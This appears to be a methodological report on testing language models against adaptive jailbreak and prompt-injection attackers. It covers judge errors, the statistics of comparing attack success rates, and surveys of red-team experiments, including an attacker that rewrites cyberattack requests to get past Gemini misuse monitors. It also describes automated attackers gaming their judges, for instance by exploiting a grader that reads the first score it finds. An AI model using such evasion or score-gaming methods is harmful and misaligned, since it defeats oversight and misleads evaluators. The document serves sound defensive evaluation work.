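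| Full adaptation | Shows it its own attempts and this target's replies instead | Information about this target |

A higher row number doesn't guarantee a higher success rate. Disguising a request can make an attack less successful. Hong and colleagues found that the small model Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of direct requests, but to only 24.8% on average when the requests were rewritten using 16 attacks. The model sometimes could not follow the rewritten request. Without the direct requests for comparison, a tester might have mistaken this failure for resistance.

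A stock message can also beat an attacker model. In He and colleagues' test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a single prepared template from CodeAttack succeeded 62% of the time on its first call, a higher rate than PAIR reached in ten calls. The fixed list should have one prompt for each call in the budget, or it will run out while the other attackers continue. The target should also run at its normal temperature. He and colleagues set it to zero, which makes replies nearly deterministic, so repeating the direct prompt would rarely change the result.

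Skipping rows makes a result harder to interpret. *MAJIC* (2025) tested three ways of choosing from the same pool of disguises on GPT-4o. Using a fixed order succeeded 68.5% of the time, and choosing at random after each failure succeeded 65.2% of the time. Choosing with a table of which disguise should follow which succeeded 95.7% of the time. Because all three drew on the same pool, the quality of the disguises cannot explain the gap. But the guided attacker started with values already in its table and updated them during the attack, so some of its advantage may have existed before it read any reply. It also needed a budget of 40 queries to reach its full result, which is more than a short test allows.

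Some testers calculate the history-blind control instead of running it. In early experiments for *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, ten adaptive turns did no better than independent repetitions of the first turn, although the attacker learned whether each attempt had passed the monitor and whether it had jailbroken the target. Such a calculation can overestimate the control's success rate if it applies one average to scenarios with different chances of success, a problem that running the control avoids. For example, if half the scenarios have a 40% chance of success per try and the rest have none, using the 20% average gives an 89% chance of success after ten tries, but the true figure is just under 50%.

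The row with another target's history is needed because a record of past attempts might help an attacker model even if the replies contained no information about the present target. The record gives the model examples to imitate and a longer prompt, and either could help. The borrowed record should therefore match the real one in length and in its mix of failures and successes. The Gemini researchers tried something close to this by showing the attacker three random attacks, successful and failed, from other starting points. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that a stored database of strategies helped a weaker attacker more than a stronger one, so the gain from a borrowed record probably depends on the attacker model.

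That work also found that updating the database during the test helped the attacker, because lessons from earlier scenarios were useful in later ones. An attacker with such a memory draws on more than 15 attempts in the later scenarios. The tester should clear the memory between scenarios or count the whole sequence as one campaign.

A tester can divide the last step further by first showing the attacker only its own messages, then adding the replies, and then the scores. An attacker that sees only its own messages can already avoid repeating itself, and avoiding repetition gave a small advantage in the eight-framings example. Jain and colleagues' history-blind control removed the attempts, replies and scores together, so the gap it reveals is the combined effect of all three.

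### When the judge is wrong

Repeated attempts give the judge repeated chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 1% of failed attempts, and its mistakes are independent, an attacker who never succeeds will appear to succeed in

1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 14%

of runs of 15 attempts. A direct prompt sent once would show 1%. At 7%, the false-alarm rate that Chao and colleagues measured for PAIR's judge, the 15-attempt figure would be 66%. In practice a judge may treat near-identical refusals alike, so false alarms could build up faster for an attacker who draws out more varied replies.

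*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found that many performed close to chance. Another automated judge had already flagged all the labelled replies as harmful, so the result applies to difficult cases, not to every refusal. Judging errors can still distort the ranking of attacks. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which was allowed up to 10,000 tries per request, had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged replies that people also considered harmful.

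An attacker that sees the score can also learn to exploit the judge. Nasr and colleagues describe automated attackers that raised their score without achieving the real goal, by repeating text in a way that exploited a known bias of language models. Simple programs can be exploited too. In one of Gros and Gleave's tasks, the program that read the grader's output took the first score it found, so an attack could win by getting the grader to repeat a top score before giving a low one. When Gros and Gleave repeated the search with a program that read the last score, typical success rates often fell sharply.

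If a text search cannot determine whether an attack succeeded, a second judge that the attacker has never seen should rescore the results. This judge should use a different model and different instructions, because *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that a judge's resistance to manipulation depends heavily on both.

The tester also has to decide which prompt to give the judge along with each reply. Hong and colleagues used one judge to rescore saved ABJAttack replies twice, once with the original harmful request and once with the full attack prompt. The share marked as harmful was 71 to 87 percentage points higher with the full attack prompt, depending on which assistant had written the attacks.

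Adding judges helps less than one might expect because judges tend to misjudge the same replies. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously, and a judge did much worse than usual on replies that all the others had misjudged. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

Replaying the winning message in fresh sessions also helps check whether the original success was real. If nothing harmful appears in 20 replays, the success may have been a false alarm, or it may have been real but unlikely to recur. Someone has to check the new replies independently, or the judge may repeat its mistake. Replay is less informative for an adaptive conversation, because the later messages depend on replies that the target may not give again.

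Finally, testers should measure the judge's errors separately for each arm. For a single judged reply, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected success rate as

expected ASR = t × a + f × (1 − a),

where a is the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f the share of failures that it wrongly flags. They describe two targets that attackers truly break half the time, with a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The expected ASRs are nevertheless 60% and 46%. Those figures imply that the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures on one target, against 76% and 16% on the other. The same thing can happen between two attacks on one target.

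If the tester knows both error rates, the formula can be reversed:

a = (ASR − f) / (t − f),

which returns 50% in both cases. People who do not know which arm a reply came from should label a sample of apparent failures as well as apparent successes, since the successes alone cannot show how many the judge missed. For ASR@15 they need to label whole runs, because the error rate for one reply is not the error rate for fifteen.

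## How many runs a comparison needs

Two success rates can meet Chouldechova and colleagues' conditions for a fair comparison and still differ only by chance. Suppose the adaptive attacker gets the code out of the shop's assistant in 6 of 20 runs and the fixed attack does so in 4 of 20. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, roughly the range of true differences compatible with the data, is −17 to +37 percentage points, so feedback could help the attacker a lot, make no difference or make the attack less successful.

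The usual formula for the number of independent runs in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates the tester wants to tell apart. The 1.96 limits false positives to 5% when the attacks are equally good. The 0.84 gives 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Telling 10% from 20% takes about 196 runs per arm, and telling 10% from 15% takes about 680. For 1% and 0.5%, the figure is 4,670, as Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, also calculates. Kaur estimates that eight widely used test suites, with up to 2,100 prompts each, would detect that last difference between 15% and 59% of the time.

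A run here is one whole attack, however many attempts it contains. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has completed only one trial. With up to 15 attempts per run, 196 adaptive runs could need 2,940 calls to the target.

### Using the same scenarios in both arms

Testers often need fewer runs if they give both attackers the same scenarios. Suppose each attacks 40 scenarios once. Both succeed on 6 and both fail on 18. Only the adaptive attacker succeeds on 12, and only the fixed attacker succeeds on the other 4, so the success rates are 45% for the adaptive attacker and 25% for the fixed one.

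McNemar's test uses only the 16 scenarios on which the attackers had different results. If the attacks were equally good, each would be like a coin toss. The chance of 12 or more heads in 16 tosses is 3.8%, and doubling it to allow for a gap in either direction gives a p-value of about 0.077. Despite the 20-point gap, the result is not significant at the usual 5% level. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) reports a comparison with a similar ratio, 23 to 7, but nearly twice as many disagreements, and its p-value is 0.005.

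If the true rates were 45% and 25%, and the attackers disagreed as often as in this example, a paired test would need about 71 scenarios for 80% power, and an unpaired test would need about 85 runs per arm. Pairing reduces the required number of runs more when the same scenarios tend to be easy for both attackers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the reduction in variance. Under that formula, pairing halves the variance of the difference when two equally variable sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5.

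### More scenarios or more repeats

Repeating each scenario several times is usually easier than writing new ones, but runs on the same scenario tend to have similar results. The design effect measures how much information this costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r,

where m is the number of runs per scenario and r is the correlation between their outcomes. Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the approximate number of independent runs they are worth.

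Twenty scenarios with ten runs each make 200 runs, which would be enough to tell a 10% success rate from 20% if the runs were independent. If r, the correlation between runs of the same scenario, is 0.1, they give only as much information as about 105 independent runs. If half the scenarios have a 40% chance of success and the rest have none, r is 0.25 and the figure falls to about 62. With r at 0.25, each arm would need the following numbers to match 196 independent runs.

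| Runs per scenario | Scenarios needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 196 |
| 2 | 123 | 246 |
| 5 | 79 | 395 |
| 10 | 64 | 640 |
| 50 | 52 | 2,600 |

With fewer than 49 scenarios, no number of repeats would be enough.

The table treats the arms as separate samples. If both arms use the same scenarios, the difficulty they share cancels out, and the number of runs needed depends on how much the gap between the attackers varies from scenario to scenario. Feedback probably helps more in some scenarios than in others, so adding new scenarios improves the comparison more than repeating old ones. In one of Miller's examples, two models answer the same 198 questions. Collecting ten answers to each question instead of one reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By the same formula, unlimited answers to the original questions would reduce it only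 to 6.6 points, while asking 1,980 questions once each would reduce it to 4.2.

Scenarios can also resemble one another. *Learning to Inject* (2026) compares a trained attacker with fixed templates on AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. McNemar's test gives p-values below 0.0001 on three targets, each with 949 pairs of a user task and an injected task. But Bhatti and Vaddina (*False Floors*, 2026) note that the benchmark's 949 scenarios fall into 40 groups of user tasks. Treating the scenarios as independent probably makes those p-values too small. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test, where many questions shared a passage.

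A common remedy is to resample whole groups. The tester draws groups at random with replacement, recalculates the difference between the attackers, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the difference varies. *PACE* (2026), which tests a defence for agents, includes a plan to do this wherever several attacks share a task.

### When an attack never succeeds

If every run fails, the simplest confidence interval, the success rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, has zero width. The Wilson interval instead runs from 0 to 3.84/(n + 3.84), where n is the number of runs. One fixed template in *Learning to Inject* failed in all 144 tests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gives a Wilson interval from 0% to 2.6%.

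A quicker method is the rule of three, which puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence, after n failures in a row. This approximates the success rate at which that many straight failures would have a 5% chance. For 520 failures, the limit is about 0.58%, close to the exact 0.57%. The rule is too rough for small samples, where the tester should solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 directly. Most cells of Jain and colleagues' main experiment had five runs, and five failures in five runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 45%.

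These limits assume independent runs, and a failed attack is weak evidence for a defence if the attack would have failed without it. Bhatti and Vaddina examined four protective settings for agents, each with no successful attacks in 130 runs. Counting all 130 runs gives an upper limit of 2.8% on the success rate, but 30 of them had no undefended attack to compare with, and another 30 used an attack that had never worked on that model without the defence. The other 70 runs give a limit of 5.1%. When Bhatti and Vaddina also matched the way the agent was run, only ten informative runs remained, with a limit of 30.8%.

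### "Not significant" does not mean "equal"

The tester who had 6 successes against 4, in 20 runs each, can correctly report no significant difference but can't conclude that feedback adds nothing, because the data are compatible with a gain of 37 percentage points. Similarly, the p-value of 0.57 that Jain and colleagues report for the difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 does not show that the two models are equally secure.

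To support a claim of no useful difference, the tester must first choose an equivalence margin, the largest difference too small to matter. The shop might decide that a gain of less than 5 points would not justify the cost of adaptive testing. After the test, the tester can claim equivalence if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5 points. (The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.)

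This takes many runs. If both attacks really succeed 10% of the time, an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points requires

(1.645 + 1.28)² × 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.05² ≈ 617

independent runs per arm. The early Gemini finding that ten adaptive turns did no better than repetition would need this kind of support before anyone used it to drop adaptive testing.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes its equivalence bounds in advance and runs a null test that compares two samples from the same model. Someone testing attacks could run a similar null test by randomly splitting the fixed arm's scenarios into two halves, keeping all the runs on a scenario together, and analysing the halves as if they came from different attackers. If much more than 5% of repeated splits show a significant difference, the analysis is probably treating related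 runs as independent.

### Many comparisons and early stopping

With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is 64%. Holm's method corrects for this. The tester sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. *PACE* specifies this correction within each family of related comparisons.

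Checking the results repeatedly has a similar effect. When no difference exists, a tester who checks five times at equal intervals and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05 will still find one about 14% of the time. The tester should either fix the number of runs beforehand or use a sequential design, which sets stricter thresholds for early checks. An individual run can stop at its first success, because ASR@k depends only on whether a success has occurred.

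### Estimating success within T attempts

For some arms, the tester can estimate ASR@T without running many separate sequences of T attempts. If attempts are independent, as with a repeated direct prompt or a history-blind attacker, the tester can make N attempts on a scenario and count M successes. The obvious estimate uses M/N as the chance of success per attempt:

1 − (1 − M/N)ᵀ.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, needed the same quantity to measure how often a model writes a working program within a given number of tries. They warn that this plug-in estimate is biased, and use another. Imagine choosing T of the N attempts at random. Writing C(N, T) for the number of possible choices, C(N − M, T) of them contain only failures. The share with at least one success is therefore

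1 − C(N − M, T) / C(N, T).

This estimate is unbiased for any T up to N. Each choice is a sample of T independent attempts, so its chance of including a success is the true ASR@T, and averaging over all the choices leaves the expected value unchanged.

With 20 attempts, one success and T = 10, the plug-in estimate is 0.40. The unbiased estimate is 0.50, because a random half of the attempts includes the one success half the time. One sample is not enough to tell which estimate is closer to the truth. But if the true chance of success per attempt were 5%, the true ASR@10 would be 40%, and over many such tests the plug-in estimate would average about 34% and the unbiased one 40%. The plug-in estimate is too low on average because ASR@T rises more slowly as the chance per attempt increases, so overestimating that chance raises the result by less than an equal underestimate lowers it.

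An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. In 20 attempts, the estimate of ASR@10 is 0% with no successes, 50% with one and 76% with two. The tester should calculate ASR@10 for each scenario and then average the results, so that the average reflects the differences between scenarios.

The formula does not suit an adaptive attacker, whose fifth message depends on the previous four. For that arm, and for a fixed list used in a set order, the tester has to count how many complete runs succeed within T attempts. Attempts that look repeated may also be copies of one another. In one arm of *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), the stored responses were copies of a single attempt, so the formula did not describe a real search.

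If T is larger than N, no unbiased estimate exists, as *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves. The tester then has to assume something about how the chance of success varies between scenarios. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, use mixtures of beta distributions on mathematics and science questions. From ten trials per question, they estimated the success rate averaged over horizons of 1 to 60 attempts. Their average error was 2.9 points, compared with 5.1 for the plug-in method. They recommend the unbiased formula when there are enough trials to use it.

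### Runs that end early

A curve of success against attempts shows more than a single ASR, but some runs may end before the planned limit. Suppose 4 of 20 runs succeed within five attempts, a server fault then ends six others, and two of the remaining ten succeed by the tenth attempt. The ASR is 30% if the interrupted runs count as failures and 43% if they are left out.

It is better to treat the interrupted runs as censored, meaning that the tester knows they had not succeeded after five attempts but not what would have happened next. They count for the first five attempts and then drop out. Of the 20 runs at the start, 80% were still unsuccessful after five attempts, and 80% of the ten that continued were still unsuccessful after ten. The estimated ASR@10 is

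1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%.

This calculation, known as the Kaplan–Meier method, assumes that the interruptions were unrelated to the attack's chance of success. A server fault may meet that condition. But if the shop suspends the attacker's account for suspicious messages, the defence has worked, and the tester should count the run as a failed attack.

Runs that reach the limit without success are also censored. Jain and colleagues stopped at 15 attempts, when their success curve was still rising, so their unsuccessful runs do not show that the targets would have resisted a longer attack.

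### A gain that depended on the weights

Even with plenty of runs, the way a tester averages the results can change the conclusion. Bhatti and Vaddina reanalysed 1,342 logged attacks on undefended agents, covering five models and six attack templates, in which malicious instructions reached the agent through its skill files. They simulated an attacker who knew which model it faced and chose the template with the highest success rate on that model in half of the repeated runs. They then scored that choice on the other half. This attacker adapts before the test but does not change the template in response to replies during it.

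The average success rate rose from 70.3% with one fixed template for all the models to 80.6% with a template chosen for each model. However, the two sets of runs had different mixes of configurations and execution modes. The mix of modes mattered because attacks in the logs succeeded 70% of the time in multi-turn mode and 23% in single-turn mode.

Bhatti and Vaddina therefore compared the templates only within cells that had the same configuration and mode. The average gain was 15.0 points when every cell counted equally, but 2.0 points, with an interval that included zero, when cells were weighted by their number of runs. A few small cells with extreme success rates dominated the equally weighted average. For example, if one cell has five runs and a gain of 60 points, and another has 95 runs and no gain, the average gain is 30 points with equal weights and 3 points when weighted by runs.

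Weighting configurations equally estimates the gain in a typical configuration, while weighting them by number of runs estimates the gain across the logged mix of configurations, which may not resemble real use. Either can be reasonable, but a tester who chooses after seeing the results can pick the weighting that gives the result they prefer. Another of Bhatti and Vaddina's results depended much less on the weighting. The share of attacks that the models flagged as suspicious fell by about 4 points under both weightings, although the whole fall came from one model, GPT-5.4.

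### A protocol to fix before testing

Kaur recommends registering the sampling plan and decision criteria publicly before the test. For the shop's assistant and similar targets, a short plan could specify the following:

1. The main comparison is full adaptation against the history-blind control, measured by ASR@15.
2. The smallest gain worth detecting is 10 points, and the equivalence margin is 5 points.
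3. A pilot on separate scenarios estimates the success rates and the correlation between repeats. The tester uses these to set the number of scenarios and runs, which then stays fixed.
4. Both arms use the same scenarios, and every scenario has equal weight unless the operator has data on real use.
5. With one run per scenario, the analysis uses McNemar's test. With repeats, it resamples whole scenarios, or whole groups of related ones.
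6. All other comparisons are listed in advance and corrected by Holm's method.
7. Server faults are censored, account suspensions count as failures, and the report gives the rate of technical failures separately. *PACE* removes any result with more than 5% technical failures from its main table.
8. The tester publishes the successes and runs for each scenario and arm, so that others can apply different weights.

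Free software such as *evalci* (2026) can handle the paired, grouped and multiple comparisons.

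## Experiments that give both attackers the same number of attempts

Few published experiments give an adaptive attacker and a blind one the same number of attempts, and the two that most resemble a short test of an application had opposite results. Jain and colleagues found that attackers succeeded in about a third of runs when they could see their earlier attempts, and in none when they could not. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that their attacker did better when it started afresh every time. In several other experiments, attackers did better with feedback, but most of these experiments allowed far more attempts or matched the attackers less closely.

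### Fifteen attempts at 21 scenarios

In each of Jain and colleagues' scenarios, the target does a routine job, such as reviewing code or summarising a meeting, and the attacker controls one piece of the text it reads. Eleven scenarios involve indirect injection and six involve leaks of private data. The other four cover insecure output, software supply chains and extraction of the system prompt. A program checks each output for a specific violation, such as a security score of at least 70 for a particular vendor.

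Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models, including itself, five times per scenario, for a total of 945 runs. The attacker kept its earlier messages, the target's replies and the checker's feedback, while the target began a new session for every attempt. A run ended at the first success or after 15 attempts.

| Attempts counted | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Successful runs out of 945 |
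|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 3 |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 35 |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 48 |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 85 |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 108 |

The totals depend on the scoring. A broader check that also counts protected text the target repeats while refusing gives 152 successes and makes Opus 4.6 look more vulnerable than GPT-5.4 (15.2% versus 10.8%). In their conference abstract, Jain and colleagues report the range at 15 attempts as 8.3% to 19.0%.

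Repetition alone could produce a rise of about this size. An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt who learned nothing from earlier attempts would reach 14% after 15 attempts. Even the two targets with no first-attempt successes in 315 runs could have a true first-attempt rate of 1.2%, which would give about 17% after 15 attempts.

The shape of the curve is more informative. The first attempt brought 3 new successes, and the next two together brought 32. If the chance of success stayed the same throughout each run, the first attempt should bring at least as many new successes as any later one, because the easiest runs end first. If the runs were also independent, a split this uneven would then have a probability below 0.1%. The later messages were therefore better than the opening ones. However, the attacker may not have needed the replies to write better messages, since an attacker that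 expects more attempts might open with a harmless probe.

### The same attackers without their history

To isolate the effect of history, Jain and colleagues ran a separate test on three scenarios, with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as both attackers and targets. Each of the 12 combinations of scenario, attacker and target had three runs with history and three without, and every run allowed up to 15 attempts. Attackers with history succeeded in 13 of 36 runs, and attackers without history succeeded in none of their 36 (p = 0.00007). If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 19 to 52 percentage points. In two of the 13 successes, the target approved code that the attacker had already repaired. Excluding those two leaves 11 successes with history and none without.

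The size of the gap depends on the choice of scenarios. In the main experiment, the same pairings of attacker and target succeeded in 19 of 60 runs on these three scenarios (32%), but in 41 of 420 across all 21 (9.8%). History could therefore have added at most about ten points across the full set, even if blind attackers never succeeded.

Most of the gain also came from one attacker. Opus 4.6 won 11 of its 18 runs with history, including at least one in every combination of scenario and target. GPT-5.4 won 2 of 18, which is too few to distinguish from its blind score of zero (p = 0.49).

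Jain and colleagues randomised the order of eight large jobs, each with one attacker, one target and one arm, rather than the order of individual runs. A temporary change in a model provider's service could therefore have affected a whole arm for one pairing of attacker and target. This seems unlikely to explain a gap that appears against both targets and in all three scenarios.

A more serious problem is that the blind attacker may have repeated itself. It wrote up to 540 messages without a success, but it couldn't see what it had already tried. If it wrote nearly the same opening message each time, 15 attempts gave it little more chance of success than one, and opening messages rarely worked in the main experiment. The test had no arm with 15 deliberately different messages. The test shows that these attackers, Opus 4.6 in particular, needed their history, but not whether they needed the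 target's replies or only a record of what they had already tried.

### Replays, and a target that remembers

Jain and colleagues reused 62 successful message sequences as fixed attacks, replaying each one unchanged three times against each of the three targets. The sequences succeeded in 125 of 186 replays against the original target (67%) and in 44 of 372 against the other two (12%). Messages found with feedback therefore mostly worked again on the original target without it, but a third of those replays failed, so some of the original successes probably involved luck.

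Attack sequences transferred very unevenly between models. Those that had beaten GPT-5.4 succeeded in 26 of 36 replays against Gemini, while those that had beaten Gemini succeeded in 6 of 114 against GPT-5.4. This is partly because the models have different weaknesses. In a larger repeat of one scenario, the attacker inserted invented reviewer scores into a response about a conference paper. Gemini accepted the paper in 26 of 60 runs, GPT-5.4 in 1 and Opus in none. In another scenario, which involved a previous user's password, Opus failed in 30 of 60 runs and Gemini in 3. A sequence that exploits one model's weakness will fail on a model without that weakness, whether or not the attacker used feedback to find it.

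Another control, with Opus as the attacker, tested whether the target's memory matters. Attacks succeeded in 31 of 54 runs with fresh sessions, but in only 17 of 54 when the target retained the earlier attempts in memory. Most of the drop came from the meeting-notes scenario, where successes fell from 13 of 18 to 1 of 18. In the other two scenarios combined, successes fell from 18 of 36 to 16 of 36.

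The attacker's instructions had an even larger effect. When they wrongly described the target as remembering the conversation, success fell from 31 of 54 runs to 2. If the attacker without feedback has instructions that don't suit the test, feedback could therefore look more valuable than it is.

### Starting afresh beat adapting

An appendix to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes an attacker that Google DeepMind researchers used to test their misuse detectors. The attacker rewrote requests for help with cyberattacks, trying to get past a monitor and obtain a harmful answer. After each attempt, it saw its history and whether it had achieved either aim. A judge compared the reply with the answer that a Gemini model without safety training gave to the original request, so the attacker could not succeed by making the request harmless.

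The researchers chose 100 requests at random and ran the attacker 20 times on each, for up to ten steps. For each request, they used the share of successful first steps to calculate how often at least one of several independent first steps would succeed. They compared this with the success rate of the adaptive runs after the same number of steps. Repeating the first step had the higher success rate for every number of steps above one.

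The comparison is reasonably fair, although the researchers calculated the repetition rate instead of running a separate arm. They calculated it separately for each request, and the calculation is biased against repetition. The attacker model also drafted each of the 20 first steps separately, so the control resembles an attacker that can't see its earlier attempts more than someone resending one message.

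First steps succeeded about 20% of the time, so repeating the first step ten times may have succeeded so often that feedback could add little. But repetition also did better than feedback at two steps, where it could succeed at most 36% of the time, so its high success rate at ten steps cannot be the whole explanation. With feedback, the second step differed only in that the attacker had seen the first one fail, and on average this seems to have made its next message worse than a fresh start.

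Raising first-step success to 26% with better attacker instructions did not change the result. When the attacker also saw three attacks from other runs, adaptation beat repetition by only a negligible margin, even though those extra attacks did not count toward the attacker's limit. The experiment tested one attacker design and one kind of request, but it shows that a working feedback loop can provide no benefit over ten attempts.

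### Someone else's history helped almost as much

*CoER* (2026), which presents a defence against adaptive injections, includes a larger history test with fewer attempts in its appendix. A trained attacker could make at most three injections against an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B, and each arm had 1,187 cases.

| What the attacker could use | ASR |
|---|---|
| Its full history and feedback | 38.8% |
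| History without the target's updated behaviour | 36.8% |
| History from other tasks in place of its own | 36.0% |
| History without its own earlier attempts | 35.8% |
| No history or feedback | 29.6% |

Full feedback added 9.2 points compared with no feedback, even though the attacker could see the results of at most two injections before making its last one. If the cases were independent, the 95% interval for this gain would be about 5 to 13 points.

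An attacker given history from other tasks kept about 70% of the gain. Only 2.8 points depended on the history being from the right task, and the same rough calculation puts that difference between −1 and +7 points. Much of the benefit may have come from general lessons or from having examples in the prompt. The blind arm may also have been at a disadvantage, since a model trained to use a history may write poorly without one.

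### Changing the attacker's weights

An attacker that learns only from text in its prompt may not learn much. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead updates the attacker's weights during the attack. The attacker writes a batch of prompts, scores the target's replies and adjusts a small set of added weights to make prompts like the best ones more likely. It then writes the next batch. The weights are reset before each new request.

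Hu and colleagues tested the same attacker with and without updates, and each version wrote 120 prompts per request. The version without updates, called best-of-N, was the control. The requests came from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and the tests covered four targets and three ways of writing attacks. Updating the attacker raised the average success rate from 55.9% to 72.4%, and the rate rose by 9 to 23 percentage points in each of the 12 combinations.

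This is good evidence that feedback can help when an attacker has 120 attempts, although the two attackers were not fully matched. Part of the score came from asking the target to grade its own replies, and those calls were not counted in the budget. The attacker also learned from the same classifier that helped decide whether it had succeeded. Hu and colleagues rescored some of the results with a separate Gemini judge, and the updated attacker still did better.

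The gain also seems to depend on careful tuning. In one combination, against Llama-3-8B, the full method scored 66% and the control scored 49%. Versions of the method with one component changed all scored between 46% and 56%.

Hu and colleagues also report that the updated attacker solved 23% to 69% of the requests on which the control had failed. These figures overstate the benefit of learning, because a second run of the control would have solved some of those requests by chance. Better evidence of learning is that the control's success curve flattened while the updated attacker kept solving hard requests in later rounds. The two attackers are identical until the first update, so the experiment provides little evidence about the first few attempts.

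PAIR and TAP, which use feedback without changing any weights, averaged success rates of only about 14% and 15% with the same 120 attacker generations. These rates appear to support the Google DeepMind result, but they are surprisingly low, given that a single attempt averaged 8.5% and both methods normally send several prompts before they use any replies. Misleading feedback alone is therefore unlikely to explain them. The methods may have started with weaker prompts or selected poor final ones.

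### Choosing among known attacks

In two other experiments, the attacker used feedback mainly to choose among known techniques. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tried to make agents keep working after they had finished a task. An attack succeeded if the agent took more than twice its usual number of steps. The experiment covered eight agents and 60 tasks, with 20 episodes for each agent-task pair.

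| Attacker | ASR |
|---|---|
| LoopTrap, which profiles the agent, chooses a strategy and revises failed attacks | 86.3% |
| LoopTrap without the profile | 81.8% |
| The best single strategy for each agent | 71.7% |
| A language model that sees only the task description and a general instruction | 62.3% |
| Ten strategies in rotation | 56.7% |
| A random strategy each time | 56.6% |

The attackers had the same number of episodes, but LoopTrap put in more effort. It could try up to three injections per episode, each selected from three drafts. It also made eight profiling runs per agent and carried a library of successful attacks from one task to the next. When Xu and colleagues limited it to one injection per episode, its success rate fell by 6.2 points to about 80%, still above the best single strategy. Extra injections therefore explain only part of its lead. The library makes the attack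 more like a campaign than a short test, and removing it lowered the success rate by 7.9 points.

In the control arms, the rotating attacker used every strategy twice in 20 episodes, including the best one, yet scored 15 points below an attacker that used only the best. If one success in 20 episodes is enough for an attack to count as successful, rotation should do about as well or better. Without an explanation for this gap, the size of LoopTrap's lead is hard to trust.

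*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) matched the two arms more closely. Both had the same attacker model, target and judge, and each ran for 10,000 trials. The attacker model wrote attacks that combined a forbidden request with a jailbreak tactic, taken from collections of 50,500 requests and 13,311 tactics. The control arm paired requests and tactics at random. In the adaptive arm, a small neural network learned from the judge's verdicts and chose the most promising of 500 random pairs.

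| Target | Random pairs | Adaptive, cautious setting | Adaptive, aggressive setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

These are shares of individual trials, and the adaptive attacker chose what to request as well as how to disguise it, so it could raise its score by moving towards requests that the target barely resisted. On Llama-3-70B, the aggressive version's 4,500 successes covered only 1,052 different requests, while the random arm's 876 successes covered 864. The aggressive version therefore had about five times as many successes as the random arm but covered only 22% more requests. The cautious version had about a third as many successes as the aggressive one but covered more requests, 1,321.

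Much of what the network learned also applied to other targets. Zymet and colleagues trained an aggressive version on Llama-3-70B and used it on Mistral-7B without further updates. It succeeded in 55.5% of trials, almost matching the version trained on Mistral-7B. The version trained on Mistral-7B succeeded in 25.4% of trials on Llama-3-70B, well above random pairing but well below the 45.0% achieved by training on Llama-3-70B.

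### Why the results disagree

None of these experiments was designed to explain the disagreement, and they differ in many ways at once. The explanations below are therefore conjectures, though some have more support than others.

Feedback may help most when opening messages almost never work. First attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time in Jain and colleagues' main experiment and about 20% of the time in the Gemini test. If a message fails for the same reason every time, the attacker has to change it, but if it fails by chance, the attacker can try a similar one. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), 247 of TAP's 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 came at the first step. The strongest attack on the newer Fable 5.1 was PAP, which does not iterate. However, any method tends to succeed on easy requests first, so early successes do not show that later feedback was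 useless. The *CoER* result also counts against this explanation, because feedback helped there even though the blind attacker succeeded in 30% of cases.

The attackers also received different feedback. Jain and colleagues' attackers saw full replies and any text the checker had extracted, while the Gemini paper emphasises two yes-or-no verdicts. The evidence that richer feedback helps is mixed. In *Learning to Inject*, a model that compared candidate attacks raised success by 11.6 points on GPT-5-nano, where successful attacks were rare. But in *CoER*, withholding the target's updated behaviour from the attacker lowered success by only 1.9 points.

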